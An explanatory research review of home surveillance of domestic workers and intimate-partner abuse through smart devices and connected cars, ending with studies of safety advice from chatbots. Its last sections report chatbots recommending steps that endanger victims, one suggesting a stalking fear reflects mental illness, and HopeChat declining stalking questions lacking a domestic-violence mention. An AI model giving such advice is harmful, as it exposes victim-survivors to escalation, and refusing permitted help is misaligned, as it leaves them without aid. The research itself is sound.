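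Some nannies wanted to know whether the cameras were there to monitor them and how often anyone looked, but were afraid to ask because they might seem to have something to hide. The parents often took silence as a sign that nannies had no concerns. Most parents said a question would not make them suspicious. However, most also said they would be reluctant to hire a nanny who objected to being recorded, and some would wonder what she was trying to get away with. The nannies' caution therefore seems reasonable, since a nanny cannot know beforehand whether a parent will hear her question as an objection.

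Saqib and colleagues report that guests visiting friends or relatives also hesitate to raise concerns, because they don't want to strain the relationship. A guest who feels uncomfortable can go home or suggest meeting in a café next time, but a nanny has to come back in the morning, and her employers can use what they see against her. One nanny said that a family fired her after cameras showed her using her phone for about ten minutes while the child played on the floor. She believed the footage was an excuse for religious discrimination. Only her side is known, but her account shows how a recording can strengthen an employer's position in a dispute that may have little to do with childcare.

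Pay affects how much filming workers will accept. One nanny said that an employer who paid $25 an hour could film her as much as they liked, but that for $15 she would be less willing to work again for someone who had lied about cameras. Workers who need a job urgently, or whose right to stay in the country depends on it, are much less able to bargain. The American interviews provide little evidence about these workers, because the researchers chose not to ask about immigration status and only the two au pairs lived with their employers.

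### When the camera interprets and the speaker remembers

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) fills part of that gap with interviews of 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom. They included nannies, carers, cleaners and a gardener, and ten were migrants. All regularly encountered devices with AI functions in their employers' homes and their own. At work these were often cameras that could recognise people, detect a baby crying or summarise events.

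Several live-in workers found cameras with AI alerts more troubling than ordinary ones. If a nanny takes two minutes to reach a crying baby, someone has to watch an ordinary camera's video to notice, whereas a camera that detects crying can log when the crying began. Workers feared that employers would use these alerts to measure how quickly they responded, even if the workers were busy with another child and had no say in how the alerts worked. One nanny recalled a camera turning towards her while she held a crying baby, and felt that it was judging what kind of person she was. The interviews are good evidence of this fear, but they include no clear case of an employer punishing someone because of an AI alert.

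The workers had more concrete grounds for their concern about stored data. The same nanny found that an employer's smart speaker still held a previous worker's name, and she wondered what it would keep about her after she left. Other workers said that employers should delete workers' recordings when the job ends. A former employee usually cannot check whether they have, because the data is stored in the employer's account.

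Some employers also asked workers to review what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, had said to an AI speaker. This gave the workers access to the device's history, but not in a way they had asked for. They became responsible for monitoring the children and feared blame if they missed something.

Interviewees described employment agencies, which could have helped workers negotiate, as siding with employers. One worker said agencies took 20% to 30% of the first month's salary and rarely considered workers' interests. Another asked for privacy training, but the agency did not offer it. Contracts might mention "CCTV" or "security systems" without explaining that a camera could analyse sound or behaviour, or how long the employer would keep the results. Several migrants felt unable to refuse a home full of cameras because they feared losing their job or visa, or being blacklisted for future placements.

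The most serious account came from a live-in nanny who had cameras in her bedroom. She said her employer saw on camera that a colleague was using a phone, slapped the colleague and demanded to inspect the phone. When the employer later demanded the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once. Nothing comparable appears in the American interviews. The employer was violent with or without a camera, but the camera meant the workers could not escape the employer's attention even when alone.

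Some workers were comfortable with cameras. A cleaner who worked for a government official, in a home with more than 20 cameras and a team of bodyguards, felt entirely safe there. Others valued recordings as evidence in disputes, as some American nannies did. In an earlier British study that Saqib and colleagues discuss, Słupska and others found that migrant domestic workers worried most about government surveillance, then about scams and harassment, and then about monitoring by employers.

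The British interviews are limited because the researchers recruited only people who already worked around AI devices, did not inspect the devices, and did not speak to employers or agencies. Only seven of the 18 workers were listed as having an agency, so the complaints about agencies come from a small number of people. The complaints are still plausible because the employer is usually the agency's paying client.

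### What people do about it

Almost everything known about bystanders' behaviour comes from their own accounts, and they often say they would act more boldly than they have. Most of the American nannies said they would quit if they found a hidden camera, but several had found cameras their employers had not mentioned, and not all of them left. Some preferred to ask for an explanation, and a few thought they had to accept the cameras. A few had turned down jobs because of undisclosed cameras. None of the 16 parents knew of a nanny who had quit or declined a job over cameras, though a nanny who leaves for that reason may not tell the parents why.

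Smaller adjustments were much more common. Nannies stepped out of view to take a break, change clothes or finish a bag of crisps. Some found it harder to be silly with the children when they thought someone might be watching, which is a loss for the child too. In Britain, workers turned their backs to cameras, lowered their voices and avoided personal conversations near speakers. Some also changed how they used devices at home. One put a sticker on the front door to warn people about the doorbell camera, and others switched off facial recognition or cloud backups.

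Researchers in Hong Kong got somewhat closer to everyday behaviour by combining interviews with diaries. According to a summary by Abu-Salma and colleagues, Filipina nannies in the study sometimes tried to evade the cameras and felt that they did not give their best care while being watched. But diaries still record what people choose to write down. No study described here compared the same nanny's work with and without a camera, so there is little evidence for either the belief among parents that cameras improve childcare or the belief among nannies that they make it worse.

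Asking for changes sometimes worked. A British carer persuaded an employer to move a camera from the bedroom to the living room, and got a response after complaining about another that covered the bathroom. Other employers put security first and refused even to turn a camera. A statistical study of domestic workers in China, also cited by Abu-Salma and colleagues, found that cameras had no direct effect on job satisfaction, but had an effect that depended on whether workers had faced discrimination because of their job. This fits the interviews, in which workers cared a great deal about how employers treated them and used the footage.

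One of the American nannies left a family who constantly checked the cameras and texted her about things she was doing wrong. Her next two employers both asked whether she minded their cameras and offered to take them down. She let the cameras stay up, and when the interviewer asked whether she would change any privacy settings, she said those were up to the parents.

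## How are shared devices used in intimate-partner abuse, and how often?

Someone whose partner controls the household's devices can't escape them by going home, as most nannies can escape an employer's camera. The partner may also keep control after moving out. In *Abuse Vectors* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues sorted the ways abusers use connected devices into four patterns, which they call abuse vectors. They wanted the scheme to help identify remedies, because someone who suspects a hidden camera needs different help from someone whose husband watches her through a camera they chose together.

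### Four abuse vectors

The scheme is a decision tree with up to three questions. The first is whether the victim-survivor knows that the device exists and where it is. If not, the case is covert spying, regardless of who owns the device or what it does. If so, the second question is whether the abuser owns or co-owns the device. Anything the abuser shares with others in the abuser's own home counts as co-owned. If the abuser neither owns nor co-owns the device and should not have access to it at the time, the case is unauthorized access.

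If the abuser owns or co-owns the device, the next step in the tree is based on the function that the abuser relies on. The case is repurposing if the device would still be usable without that function, and intended use if it would not.

Knittel (2023) describes an example of covert spying in *Smart Homes, Smart Harms*. A woman she calls Maggie had separated from an abusive boyfriend soon after their baby was born. He began to contact her whenever she went out and seemed to know where she was going and with whom. She could not work out how until her new boyfriend asked why she kept a camera behind the television. Her former partner had put wireless cameras in her home while visiting their son, and could watch them from his phone. He would not tell her how many there were. She and her new boyfriend searched the house and hired an expert to check it, but she still worried that it could happen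 again.

In one case of unauthorized access from the web pages that Stephenson and colleagues collected, a man changed the password for his Ring doorbell twice and then found that his former partner could still access it. Amazon said the old access should have ended within an hour, but it had not.

"Unauthorized" here means that the person should no longer have access, though the device may still allow it. If Alex, in the hypothetical household, moved out and turned down Bea's heating from a new flat, the thermostat would still respond. The same act would have been intended use a week earlier, when Alex still lived there.

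The example of repurposing is more ambiguous. A woman searched her Amazon Echo's command history for evidence that her partner was unfaithful. By the test of function, the history is a secondary feature, because an Echo would still play music and answer questions without it. Whether one search amounts to abuse depends on the rest of the relationship, which the vectors do not cover.

As an example of intended use, the researchers quote a Reddit post by someone who thought her husband was spying on her and wanted to know how to tell when he was watching the indoor camera. She knew about the camera, it was in the home they shared, and he would have been using it for its normal purpose of viewing video.

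### Why intended use is the hardest to prevent

It is clear what would help against the other vectors. A victim-survivor can remove a hidden camera once she finds it, and she can revoke a former partner's access once she learns he still has it, provided that the revocation works on the device. A manufacturer can restrict a risky extra feature. None of these measures works against abuse through a device's intended use, because a manufacturer cannot remove video from a camera or temperature control from a thermostat, and the victim-survivor usually cannot remove the account holder.

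Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, assume that the devices work perfectly, with no bugs and no intruders. The abuser in their model is a legitimate user who has logged in properly and needs no programming skill. Ordinary security measures do nothing to stop such a person, and a strong password may even help him keep everyone else out. They judge that this kind of abuse takes less effort and carries less risk for the abuser than following someone in person. They did not measure this, but their reasoning is hard to dispute.

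A device also cannot detect why someone is looking. In the companion interviews by Stephenson and colleagues, an advocate (a trained worker who supports victim-survivors, for example at a shelter or legal service) described a man who had put cameras around the house and claimed to be protecting his family. Maggie's former partner gave a similar excuse. Many people who give this reason are sincere, and their cameras record the same kind of video.

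Finer access settings might help by sharing control more evenly, but Stephenson and colleagues warn that an abuser could use them against the victim-survivor. Better activity logs could let a victim-survivor see who changed the heating at three in the morning, but they could also let an abuser see when she came home.

### How the researchers found the four patterns

No archive of device-abuse incidents exists, so the researchers used the web as an informal one. In a trial search, they found 97 phrases in news stories, forum posts and blogs. They broke these into sentence templates and combined them with 78 devices and eight kinds of person, such as a husband, to make 21,897 search queries. Google's suggestions brought the total to 25,000. In October 2021 they ran every query and collected 70,399 different web pages from the first page of results for each.

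A classifier removed pages that were probably irrelevant, leaving 26,286. The researchers examined 320 of the pages that had come up for the most queries, including 100 from the forums Reddit and Quora, and found 162 relevant. They coded each relevant page for the device, the target and the kind of abuse, and identified 32 types of device. Seven types, such as disguised listening devices, are made for spying. Most of the others are bought for ordinary reasons, including baby monitors, kettles and a mattress. An intimate partner was a target on 118 pages, compared with 20 for relatives, 16 for roommates, 10 for neighbours and 8 for hired workers such as nannies.

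The list probably covers nearly all the devices people were discussing in English at the time. When the researchers checked the rest of the 500 most popular pages for anything new, they added only 13. A second search, on DuckDuckGo about eight months later, found 56 more relevant pages but only one new method of abuse.

The page counts are a poor guide to how often abusers use these methods. The search queries were about spying and revenge, and the page that came up most often, for 923 of them, recommended gadgets for catching a cheating spouse. The researchers counted any plausible method, even if a page described it only as possible, and did not test whether the devices could work as described. Video surveillance appeared on 94 pages, more than any other kind of spying, but that may reflect what shops advertise and journalists write about as much as what abusers do.

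### What advocates and victim-survivors described

The interviews are closer to actual cases. Between June 2022 and April 2023, Stephenson and colleagues spoke to 17 advocates and three victim-survivors connected with eight support services in the American Midwest and Northeast. The participants described 39 instances of device abuse. Each instance combines one victim-survivor, one device and one type of abuse, so a person whose former partner flickered the lights and watched the doorbell video would account for two instances.

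Audio or video surveillance came up in almost all the interviews. Some abusers watched through a shared camera, sometimes one the couple had bought together to monitor a child or pet. Others had moved out, in some cases because of a restraining order, but could still see the video. A third group hid cameras, and some posted intimate footage online.

Location tracking was about as common in the interviews. It usually involved a hidden tracker, but an ordinary alarm or garage door can also show when someone leaves and returns. One abuser could follow these movements through several devices at once, which the victim-survivor compared to being in jail. Data tracking means monitoring what people watch, browse or put in a calendar. One abuser learned from a smart speaker when the victim-survivor would be at the grocery store, and turned up there.

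Environmental harassment means disturbing the home. Flickering lights kept one victim-survivor awake, and changes in temperature raised the energy bill. In another case, the abuser put nude photographs of the victim-survivor on the home's screens. In access restriction, abusers cut people off from the internet or from their own devices. One abuser changed the code on the couple's shared lock, locking the other person out.

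| Type of abuse | Pattern | Participants who mentioned it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or video surveillance | Hidden cameras in the home | 13 |
| Audio or video surveillance | Cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the victim-survivor knew about | 11 |
| Audio or video surveillance | Access that an abuser kept after leaving the home | 4 |
| Location tracking | Hidden trackers in cars, bags or toys | 14 |
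| Location tracking | Records from alarms, garage doors or lights | 5 |
| Location tracking | Car apps | 1 |
| Data tracking | Activity and data on televisions, routers or speakers | 3 |
| Environmental harassment | Changes to heating, lights, sound or screens | 7 |
| Access restriction | Loss of devices, internet or entry to the home | 2 |

The table shows how many people mentioned each pattern, and is not a breakdown of the 39 instances. An advocate who had seen thirty hidden cameras would add one to a row, the same as an advocate who had seen one. Some participants described general patterns in their work rather than a particular case. Four advocates took part in a single group discussion, and each of the three largest figures includes all four. The figure of seven for environmental harassment may be six, because the paper lists one advocate twice.

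These interviews are good evidence that each kind of abuse happens and that advocates at different services recognise some of the same patterns. They cannot show what share of victim-survivors experience it, because the researchers sought out people who had already come across device abuse and showed them pictures of devices to prompt their memories. Even the order of the rows could mislead, because some abuse is easier to detect. A tracker found under a car seat is hard to explain away, while a husband who watches the shared doorbell may leave no trace. For reasons like these, the researchers mostly wrote "a few" or "most" instead of exact numbers.

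### Surveys of the population and of professionals

In 2023 Knittel wrote that nobody had documented how common device abuse by partners was. Large surveys usually ask about technology abuse as a whole, so they don't show how common device abuse is. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026) cites Powell and Flynn's representative survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults. In that survey, 51% had experienced technology abuse at some time, and 37% of that group said it had happened in a relationship with a current or former partner. That is about 19% of all adults, but these figures don't distinguish abuse through devices such as doorbells from abuse through text messages.

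The regulator also cites research in which 42% of women who had reported coercive control said their partner had threatened or abused them online or used technology to control or stalk them. Because these women had already been in abusive relationships, the percentage should be higher than among adults in general.

German population figures are even less specific to partners. bvvp's *Faktendossier zu häuslicher Gewalt* (2026), a fact sheet from an association of psychotherapists, states that 20.0% of women and 13.9% of men had experienced digital violence in the previous five years. The rate was over 60% among women aged 16 and 17. Few people of that age live with a partner, so shared household devices probably played no part in much of this violence.

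Ein Team gegen digitale Gewalt ("one team against digital violence"), an initiative that advises German shelters and counselling centres, asked 175 specialists how often digital abuse came up in their work on abuse by partners and others close to the victim. It came up in 51% of consultations, according to Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*. This matches the Australian figure only by coincidence, because the Australian figure is a share of adults over their lifetimes, not of consultations. The German police put the share of partner-violence cases in which the internet plays a part at about 13%.

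In 90% of the cases in the German survey, somebody had gained direct access to the victim's devices or online accounts. In about a quarter of digital abuse cases, the abuser had linked their own computer to the victim's messaging account, and in over 15% the abuser had attacked a social media account. More than one in five consultations dealt with location monitoring, mostly through small tracking devices. Smart home devices were involved in 3.2% of cases. If that is a share of digital abuse cases, they came up in fewer than 2% of consultations.

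The gap between accounts and household devices is unsurprising, because almost everyone has a phone and an email address, while many homes have no smart lock or thermostat to misuse. Even among the connected households that Apthorpe and colleagues surveyed, few had a smart thermostat. None of these surveys measured how often abusers misuse these devices in homes that have them, which would be more informative.

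The studies also use different categories. The German survey counts trackers and cars separately from smart home devices, while both American studies count all of them under device abuse. Much of the difference between the 3.2% and the results of the American interviews comes from what the researchers counted, so comparing them could easily exaggerate how much the two countries differ.

### Why the figures may be too low or too high

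The German survey probably missed cases, by its own account. It notes, as Schwarzbeck reports, that staff can document digital abuse only if they recognise it or ask about it, and that clients may leave it out because they feel ashamed or guilty. Frauenhauskoordinierung (2026), which coordinates German women's shelters, also describes the lack of technical expertise as a challenge in shelter work. Household devices may be especially easy to miss. About half of the participants in the American interviews said such devices fade into the background, so victim-survivors may not think of a familiar camera as a threat.

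Other victim-survivors never speak to a professional. In Knittel's research, which combined interviews in Michigan with a study of a Reddit community, victim-survivors avoided formal services and turned to friends and relatives, including those who were good with technology. Police figures miss even more, since a national study cited by Schwarzbeck suggests that victims report only about 5% of offences. eSafety notes that population surveys tend to cover single incidents and so miss coercive control.

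Some device abuse is probably recorded under another category. An abuser who gets into a victim-survivor's Google account may also be able to access the thermostat and cameras, and a counsellor could reasonably record the whole case as account access.

The figures may also be too high. "Some form" of technology abuse can mean one nasty message or ten years of surveillance, and a lifetime measure counts both the same way. Counsellors meet people who have sought help, so their 51% cannot be applied to all abusive relationships. Staff interested in digital abuse may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

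Suspected abuse is harder to count. One advocate told Stephenson and colleagues that clients often still feel watched after a mechanic has searched the car and found nothing. Some of them are probably right, because trackers are easy to hide. Others may be right that their partner knows too much but wrong about how, because the partner read their messages or asked a mutual friend. Counting every suspicion will therefore include some cases that didn't involve the suspected device, but counting only proven cases will leave out most abuse through devices that both partners legitimately use.

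The 3.2% is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of how often smart home devices play some part in the digital abuse that German services see. It would have to be far too low for household devices to be involved about as often as phones and accounts. A rare kind of abuse can still be severe, as it was for the person locked out of their own home.

### Connected cars

A connected car raises many of the same problems as a shared home, because one account may let a person see where the car is and operate parts of it remotely. In November 2026 Katharine Kemp and Emma Buxton-Namisnyk of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) published *No Safe Distance*, a study of 15 car brands sold in Australia. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026), 87% of the cars examined offered remote unlocking or access,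 80% let a user flash the lights and change the temperature remotely, and 60% could send an alert when the car left a chosen area. Some also showed video of people in or near the car, which could reveal whom a victim-survivor was meeting.

These percentages describe what cars can do, not rates of abuse. The research was also small. The Australian Human Rights Institute's *Technology facilitated abuse using connected cars* lists $15,000 in seed funding for the project.

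Other sources show that abusers use these functions. GC News' *eSafety warns smart car features can be misused in domestic violence* reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has heard from frontline workers about abusers who checked a partner's trip history, locked the car doors remotely or changed the heating to intimidate her. Some had stopped a partner from travelling beyond a certain distance by using a switch that disables the car. This kind of control is especially dangerous because a victim-survivor may need the car to escape.

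A recent criminal case from Sydney is firmer evidence than second-hand reports. *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a man who used access to his former partner's Tesla app to change the car's settings and harass her. The court convicted him of 30 domestic violence offences. *'I Am In Your Car. I Am In Your Maps,' Abuser Terrorizes* (Hughes, 2026) appears to report the same case, and notes that manufacturers designed such tracking and remote-access systems to improve safety. The headline mentions parental controls, which presumably let parents restrict teenage drivers.

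Nobody has measured how common abuse through connected cars is. Only one of the 20 participants in the American interviews mentioned a car app, but those interviews ended in April 2023, when many victim-survivors would have been driving older cars. The number of cars that an abuser could misuse is growing quickly. eSafety's *Design failures make smart cars a new weapon for violent partners* cites an estimate that more than 90% of new cars sold in Australia by 2031 will have built-in connectivity.

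The abuse vectors are also hard to apply to cars. One web page that Stephenson and colleagues analysed concerned a woman whose husband bought her a Tesla and then tracked her through its app. Their chart of devices lists abuse through cars only as intended use, the vector for which a manufacturer cannot simply remove the function. But a car still drives without phone tracking, so by the researchers' own test this looks more like repurposing.

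The classification affects what we can ask of carmakers. The UNSW researchers found that victim-survivors may be unable to switch off standard features, even after they discover the abuse. Kemp argues that carmakers should not offer a function at all when its risks are great and its benefits trivial.

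## Why is the abuse hard to prove and stop, and what help do victims get?

Many victim-survivors never find out which device their partner is using against them. Stephenson and colleagues divided the experiences in their interviews into three stages. In the first, suspecting, a victim-survivor thinks that a partner is using devices to watch or harass her. In the second, identifying, she looks for the device and for proof. In the third, mitigating, she tries to stop or reduce the abuse. Not everyone goes through these stages in order. Some go straight from a suspicion to changing passwords, while others suspect nothing until they find evidence by accident, such as the low-battery light of a hidden camera. The researchers found six barriers to identifying the abuse and 15 to mitigating it.

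### From suspicion to proof

A victim-survivor often becomes suspicious when the abuser knows something he should not, such as what was said in a private conversation at home. She thinks through which devices could have picked it up and remembers the camera. She may well be right, but her reasoning is not proof. One advocate described a client whose partner was harassing her with a smart thermostat. Only the partner controlled it, but nothing on it showed who had changed the temperature. Most participants described a similar case, in which the abuse was obvious to the victim-survivor but the device held no evidence of it.

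Even a log may not show whether an abuser has been watching. At the time of the interviews, Ring's doorbells logged when somebody watched the live video, but not who, and only for paying subscribers. Any user of the camera could delete the entries. One victim-survivor's partner said he did not have access to the doorbell on his phone, but the settings listed his phone as an authorised device, so he had lied. The victim-survivor still could not tell whether he had been watching, because he could have deleted the entries before anyone else came home. Ring now lets only the owner delete recordings, which does not help victims when the abuser is the owner.

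A device that has worked normally for years also attracts little suspicion. One advocate said clients found a tracker on the car more alarming than a camera at home, which was "hidden in plain sight". Some people found out by chance. One saw the abuser's contacts on a smart speaker's screen and realised that his account was connected to it.

Hidden devices are also difficult because somebody usually has to search for them by hand. One client showed an advocate an object and asked whether it was a tracker or part of her car, and the advocate did not know. Apple's alerts about unknown AirTags revealed some trackers, but many clients had no iPhone. Friends, mechanics and police officers sometimes found a device. A search that found nothing could have missed one, and clients often still felt watched afterwards. One advocate knew of a couple of clients who got rid of their cars because they were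 convinced the cars had trackers, though nobody could find one.

Victims who lack proof have a harder time getting help. One victim-survivor who tried to escape a household full of surveillance found that officials did not care about paperwork from someone without blood or bruises. Support services may also lack the staff to pursue a case without evidence.

### Why the usual security advice can backfire

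The usual advice after a security problem is to change the password, remove unfamiliar users, and reset the device or throw it away. This works well against a stranger in another country who has guessed a password and will probably move on to someone else. An abusive partner, however, may get an email about the change, lose the picture from a camera, or see that the kitchen speaker is unplugged, and he will have a good idea who did it.

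About half of the interview participants said that an abuser might notice changes made to stop the abuse. In one case, police helped a woman remove a GPS tracker from her vehicle, but the abuser knew her car and where she worked, and attached another within days. She ended up with more than ten over several months. An abuser who lives in the home can also undo a change. One victim-survivor kept the household's devices because the partner would have bought new ones, worsening the family's money problems.

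The greatest danger is that the abuser retaliates. Some victim-survivors therefore leave a device alone and watch what they say near it, which one advocate called a matter of life and death in some cases. The interviews do not show how often changing a password leads to worse abuse. But the victim-survivor is the one harmed by a wrong guess, so it makes sense to plan for retaliation every time.

The usual fixes can also destroy evidence. Resetting a device may erase the record of who had access to it, and a victim who deletes threatening messages can no longer show them to a court. An advocate suggested that a client who had found an AirTag keep it but not carry it with her. This limited what the abuser could learn without making it obvious that she had found the tracker, and she still had it if she needed proof.

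Some fixes are also impractical. A client whose smart lights were being used against her still needed some light to feel comfortable and sleep. A friend of one victim-survivor spent a couple of hours changing the Wi-Fi password and reconnecting everything in the house. Even people who are comfortable with technology can overlook one of the ways an abuser has access. For example, an abuser may have access through an Alexa account and separately through an Amazon Household, which links family members' accounts. Online instructions may also describe menus that an update has changed.

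Even small security tasks can be too much for a victim who is dealing with other urgent problems. A client may be looking for somewhere to live, applying for a restraining order and fighting for custody of her children in the same month. "I'm asking them to learn how to connect a router on top of it," one advocate said. Another recalled a client who had too much going on to manage an appointment to have her car searched.

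### Living together, leaving and living apart

The right step depends on where the victim-survivor is in the relationship, because the same change to a device can be dangerous at one point and necessary at another. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) groups survivors' technology practices and problems into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart.

During physical control, the abuser can see the devices and the person using them. Citing earlier research, Stephenson and colleagues note that victim-survivors who live with an abuser often limit their use of technology to avoid surveillance. Suppose that Bea, in the hypothetical household, comes to fear Alex and suspects that Alex plays back what she says to the speaker. If she unplugs it, Alex will probably realise what she suspects and can plug it in again. If she says less near it and calls an advocate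 from a friend's phone, she gives Alex no sign of her suspicion. The surveillance continues, but this may be the best option she has for now.

Timing matters most during an escape. One victim-survivor turned off the home alarm's notifications on the day of leaving, so the partner was less likely to notice. If the partner had found them off a week earlier, that might have given the plan away. Bea would also have to think about the lock, because Alex could see in its activity feed when she left, and she can't delete the entry. An advocate can help her work out what Alex will see and when, and where she will be by then.

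Once they live apart from the abuser, victim-survivors often want to cut digital ties and hide their new life. They now usually aim to revoke the abuser's access, and a password change that was too risky in the shared home may be overdue. One victim-survivor removed a former partner from the Amazon Household and moved a Roku television account into their own name.

However, device accounts do not transfer when a partner moves out. The same person had stayed in the family home with the children, where the doorbell was still tied to the former partner's Ring account. Amazon refused to unlink it without his password. Control of the smart light bulbs would also have to wait for the divorce court. Abusers can also gain access through the devices of children who travel between two homes. *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed and colleagues, 2019) describes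 several cases in which the abuser had probably reached a parent's data through a child's device.

### What advocates can and cannot do

Advocates help with safety planning, working out with the victim-survivor which steps are safe, in what order to take them, and what to do if the abuser reacts. They may also find money for her or go with her to court. All 17 advocates interviewed by Stephenson and colleagues, including some who specialised in technology abuse, lacked knowledge of device abuse or of technology in general. One admitted she sometimes just repeated what she had seen on Google.

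Advocates also have little time for each client because they see so many, and some have to give advice about years of abuse in a single phone call. They often never learn whether the advice worked, so they may repeat advice that failed. Several said they relied on colleagues who had handled similar cases, which is sensible but only helps when such a colleague is available.

Other services have part of the expertise victims need. One Wi-Fi technician examining a router noticed hidden cameras connected to it, and police officers found trackers on several clients' cars. But technicians and mechanics have no training on abuse, and not all police officers have training in technology. When one victim-survivor asked an officer for help with the devices, the officer replied that the victim-survivor probably knew more about them.

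### Technology clinics

At a technology clinic, a trained technologist meets a victim-survivor, whom the clinic calls a client, to examine her devices and accounts, and works with the people already helping her. Havron and colleagues designed one of these clinics in New York with the mayor's office responsible for domestic and gender-based violence. Before seeing any clients, they revised the procedure over 14 focus groups with 56 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers.

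Clients are referred by a professional who knows their history. The consultation has three parts, which the researchers call understand, investigate and advise. The consultant first asks what worries the client, then uses a questionnaire to cover anything the client has not raised, such as whether the children take their devices on visits to the other parent. The consultant also maps the people, devices and accounts involved. The map can show an indirect route into an account, such as a child's phone that receives the security codes for the mother's account.

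The consultant then checks the client's accounts for unfamiliar logins and for location or photo sharing. A program on the consultant's laptop searches the list of apps on the client's phone for spyware and for ordinary apps that an abuser could use to spy. The program runs on the laptop because some spyware reports newly installed apps to the abuser, so putting a security app on the phone could alert him.

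In the last part of the consultation, the consultant explains what the checks found and what the client could do. The client then discusses the results with a professional who can help with safety planning before she changes anything, so she may go home with a known problem still on her phone. A paralegal in the focus groups could think of some cases where spyware was better left in place and others where it should be removed immediately. Consultants also encourage clients to consider photographing the findings before removing anything, because family courts accept such pictures as evidence.

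The researchers reported on 44 clients. For 23 of them, consultants found potential spyware, a compromised account or a setting that an abuser could exploit. Many of the others were relieved that the checks had found nothing. Clients who heard the same from a mechanic were often not reassured. Perhaps a systematic check by someone who takes the fear seriously is easier to believe. No search can rule out everything, though, and the consultants took care not to dismiss problems they could not explain.

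The figure of 23 refers to problems found and does not show whether the abuse stopped. Finding a setting that an abuser could exploit also does not prove that he did. Still, these clients had been in contact with support services and the problems had remained, so the clinic provided something the other services had not.

*Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) analysed 33 consultations with 31 survivors from the same trial. Clients often described their problem as having been "hacked", and the consultant had to work out with them what had happened. Consultants explained what a client could do, such as changing her password, and what that would achieve, but they avoided telling her to do it, on the principle that she knew her own situation best. This was sometimes hard because clients quickly came to see consultants as experts and wanted their advice on other matters too,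 such as how to document evidence for court.

All but one of the 31 clients no longer lived with the abuser, so they were not typical of the people most at risk from household devices. Of the 77 devices they brought, 71 were phones, tablets or laptops, and the team had no set procedure for some of the rest. A client cannot easily bring a thermostat or a door lock to an appointment. The trial is therefore good evidence that clinics can find problems on phones and accounts after a separation, but it is weak evidence about what they could do for Bea while she still lives with Alex. Some advocates in the later interviews wanted a service that would examine devices in clients' homes, but Stephenson and colleagues thought this might be too dangerous, especially if the abuser still lived there.

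Consultations can be distressing too. *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions* found five ways clients' stress reactions affected the sessions and proposed a new procedure for dealing with these reactions. It drew on interviews with consultants from three clinics and transcripts from one of those clinics.

Few people can reach a technology abuse clinic. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, 2026) knew of only three in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, 2026) name another, Mavs ETA. Even if there are a few more, most victim-survivors live far from one, and many look for answers online.

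### How safe is the advice online?

Tabassum and colleagues took 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. They looked at Google's search results, other Reddit users' replies and the answers of five chatbots. For the closest comparison, they checked answers to 50 of the questions against reference answers based on official documentation and specialist guidance. In September 2025 they put these questions to the free versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to HopeChat and Ruth, two chatbots designed to support survivors of domestic violence.

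Researchers labelled an answer damaging if it recommended a step that could increase the danger or destroy evidence, such as blocking an abuser at once, deleting his messages, or resetting a device without thinking about what he might do next. They found that 17.3% of 236 relevant webpages, 13.3% of 30 relevant Reddit threads and 19.6% of 250 chatbot answers were damaging. One webpage advised a reader to delete a harasser's voicemails. Claude, GPT and Ruth each suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without mentioning the risk of renewed contact.

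These percentages do not show that Reddit is the safest place to ask, because the Reddit figure represents only four threads and leaves out all the threads that did not address the question. No thread was fully correct and complete, compared with 7.8% of the webpages and 16.8% of the chatbot answers. An answer was labelled damaging if it contained a single dangerous recommendation, even if the rest was good. The questions came from people worried about stalkers of all kinds, and none of the 11 named categories of technology was specific to smart home devices.

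Depending on the model, 46% to 88% of the general-purpose chatbots' answers gave concrete steps, compared with 11% of relevant webpages. Such steps help someone who doesn't know where to find a setting, but they also make a bad recommendation easier to carry out.

Chatbots built for survivors were no safer overall. Ruth failed to account for risks such as escalation in 44% of its answers, the highest share among the five chatbots. HopeChat seemed to make fewer unsafe recommendations, but partly because it gave little specific advice, and it declined questions about stalking that did not mention domestic violence. Claude answered one question about hidden cameras or trackers by suggesting that feeling watched might reflect a mental-health condition, before it addressed the possibility that someone was watching. That reply would hurt anyone whose partner already tells her she is imagining things.

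### What experts and survivors thought of the same answers

Prakash and colleagues tested older models but examined the answers more closely. They used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two specialised chatbots, Ruth and Aimee. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States recommends Ruth. The researchers took their questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora, and instructed the two general models to put the victim's safety first.

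Two researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and judged that 86% fell short on at least one. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The most common safety failures were omissions. 88 answers lacked a needed warning against tipping off the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 did not mention that a change could lead the abuser to escalate.

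Some of the advice made sense only if the attacker lived somewhere else. The models recommended securing the Wi-Fi 19 times when the abuser shared the home or had spyware on the victim-survivor's phone. They also suggested new passwords 11 times for accounts or devices that the couple shared. The researchers found that the models often failed to recommend securing accounts from a safe device, such as a public library computer. A safe device matters because the abuser may be able to read a new password typed on the victim-survivor's phone.

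Newer models may be far safer, but comparing these rates with the 19.6% that Tabassum and colleagues found can't establish that, because the two studies measured different things. Prakash and colleagues could mark an answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, while the damaging label required a harmful recommendation.

Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 people who had experienced technology abuse to rate answers from the four models. Each person read five answers and rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. The share of ratings that were at least somewhat confident ranged from 72% for Ruth to more than 87% for Claude and Aimee. Aimee got the best average scores for confidence and ease, although the experts had judged it the least safe.

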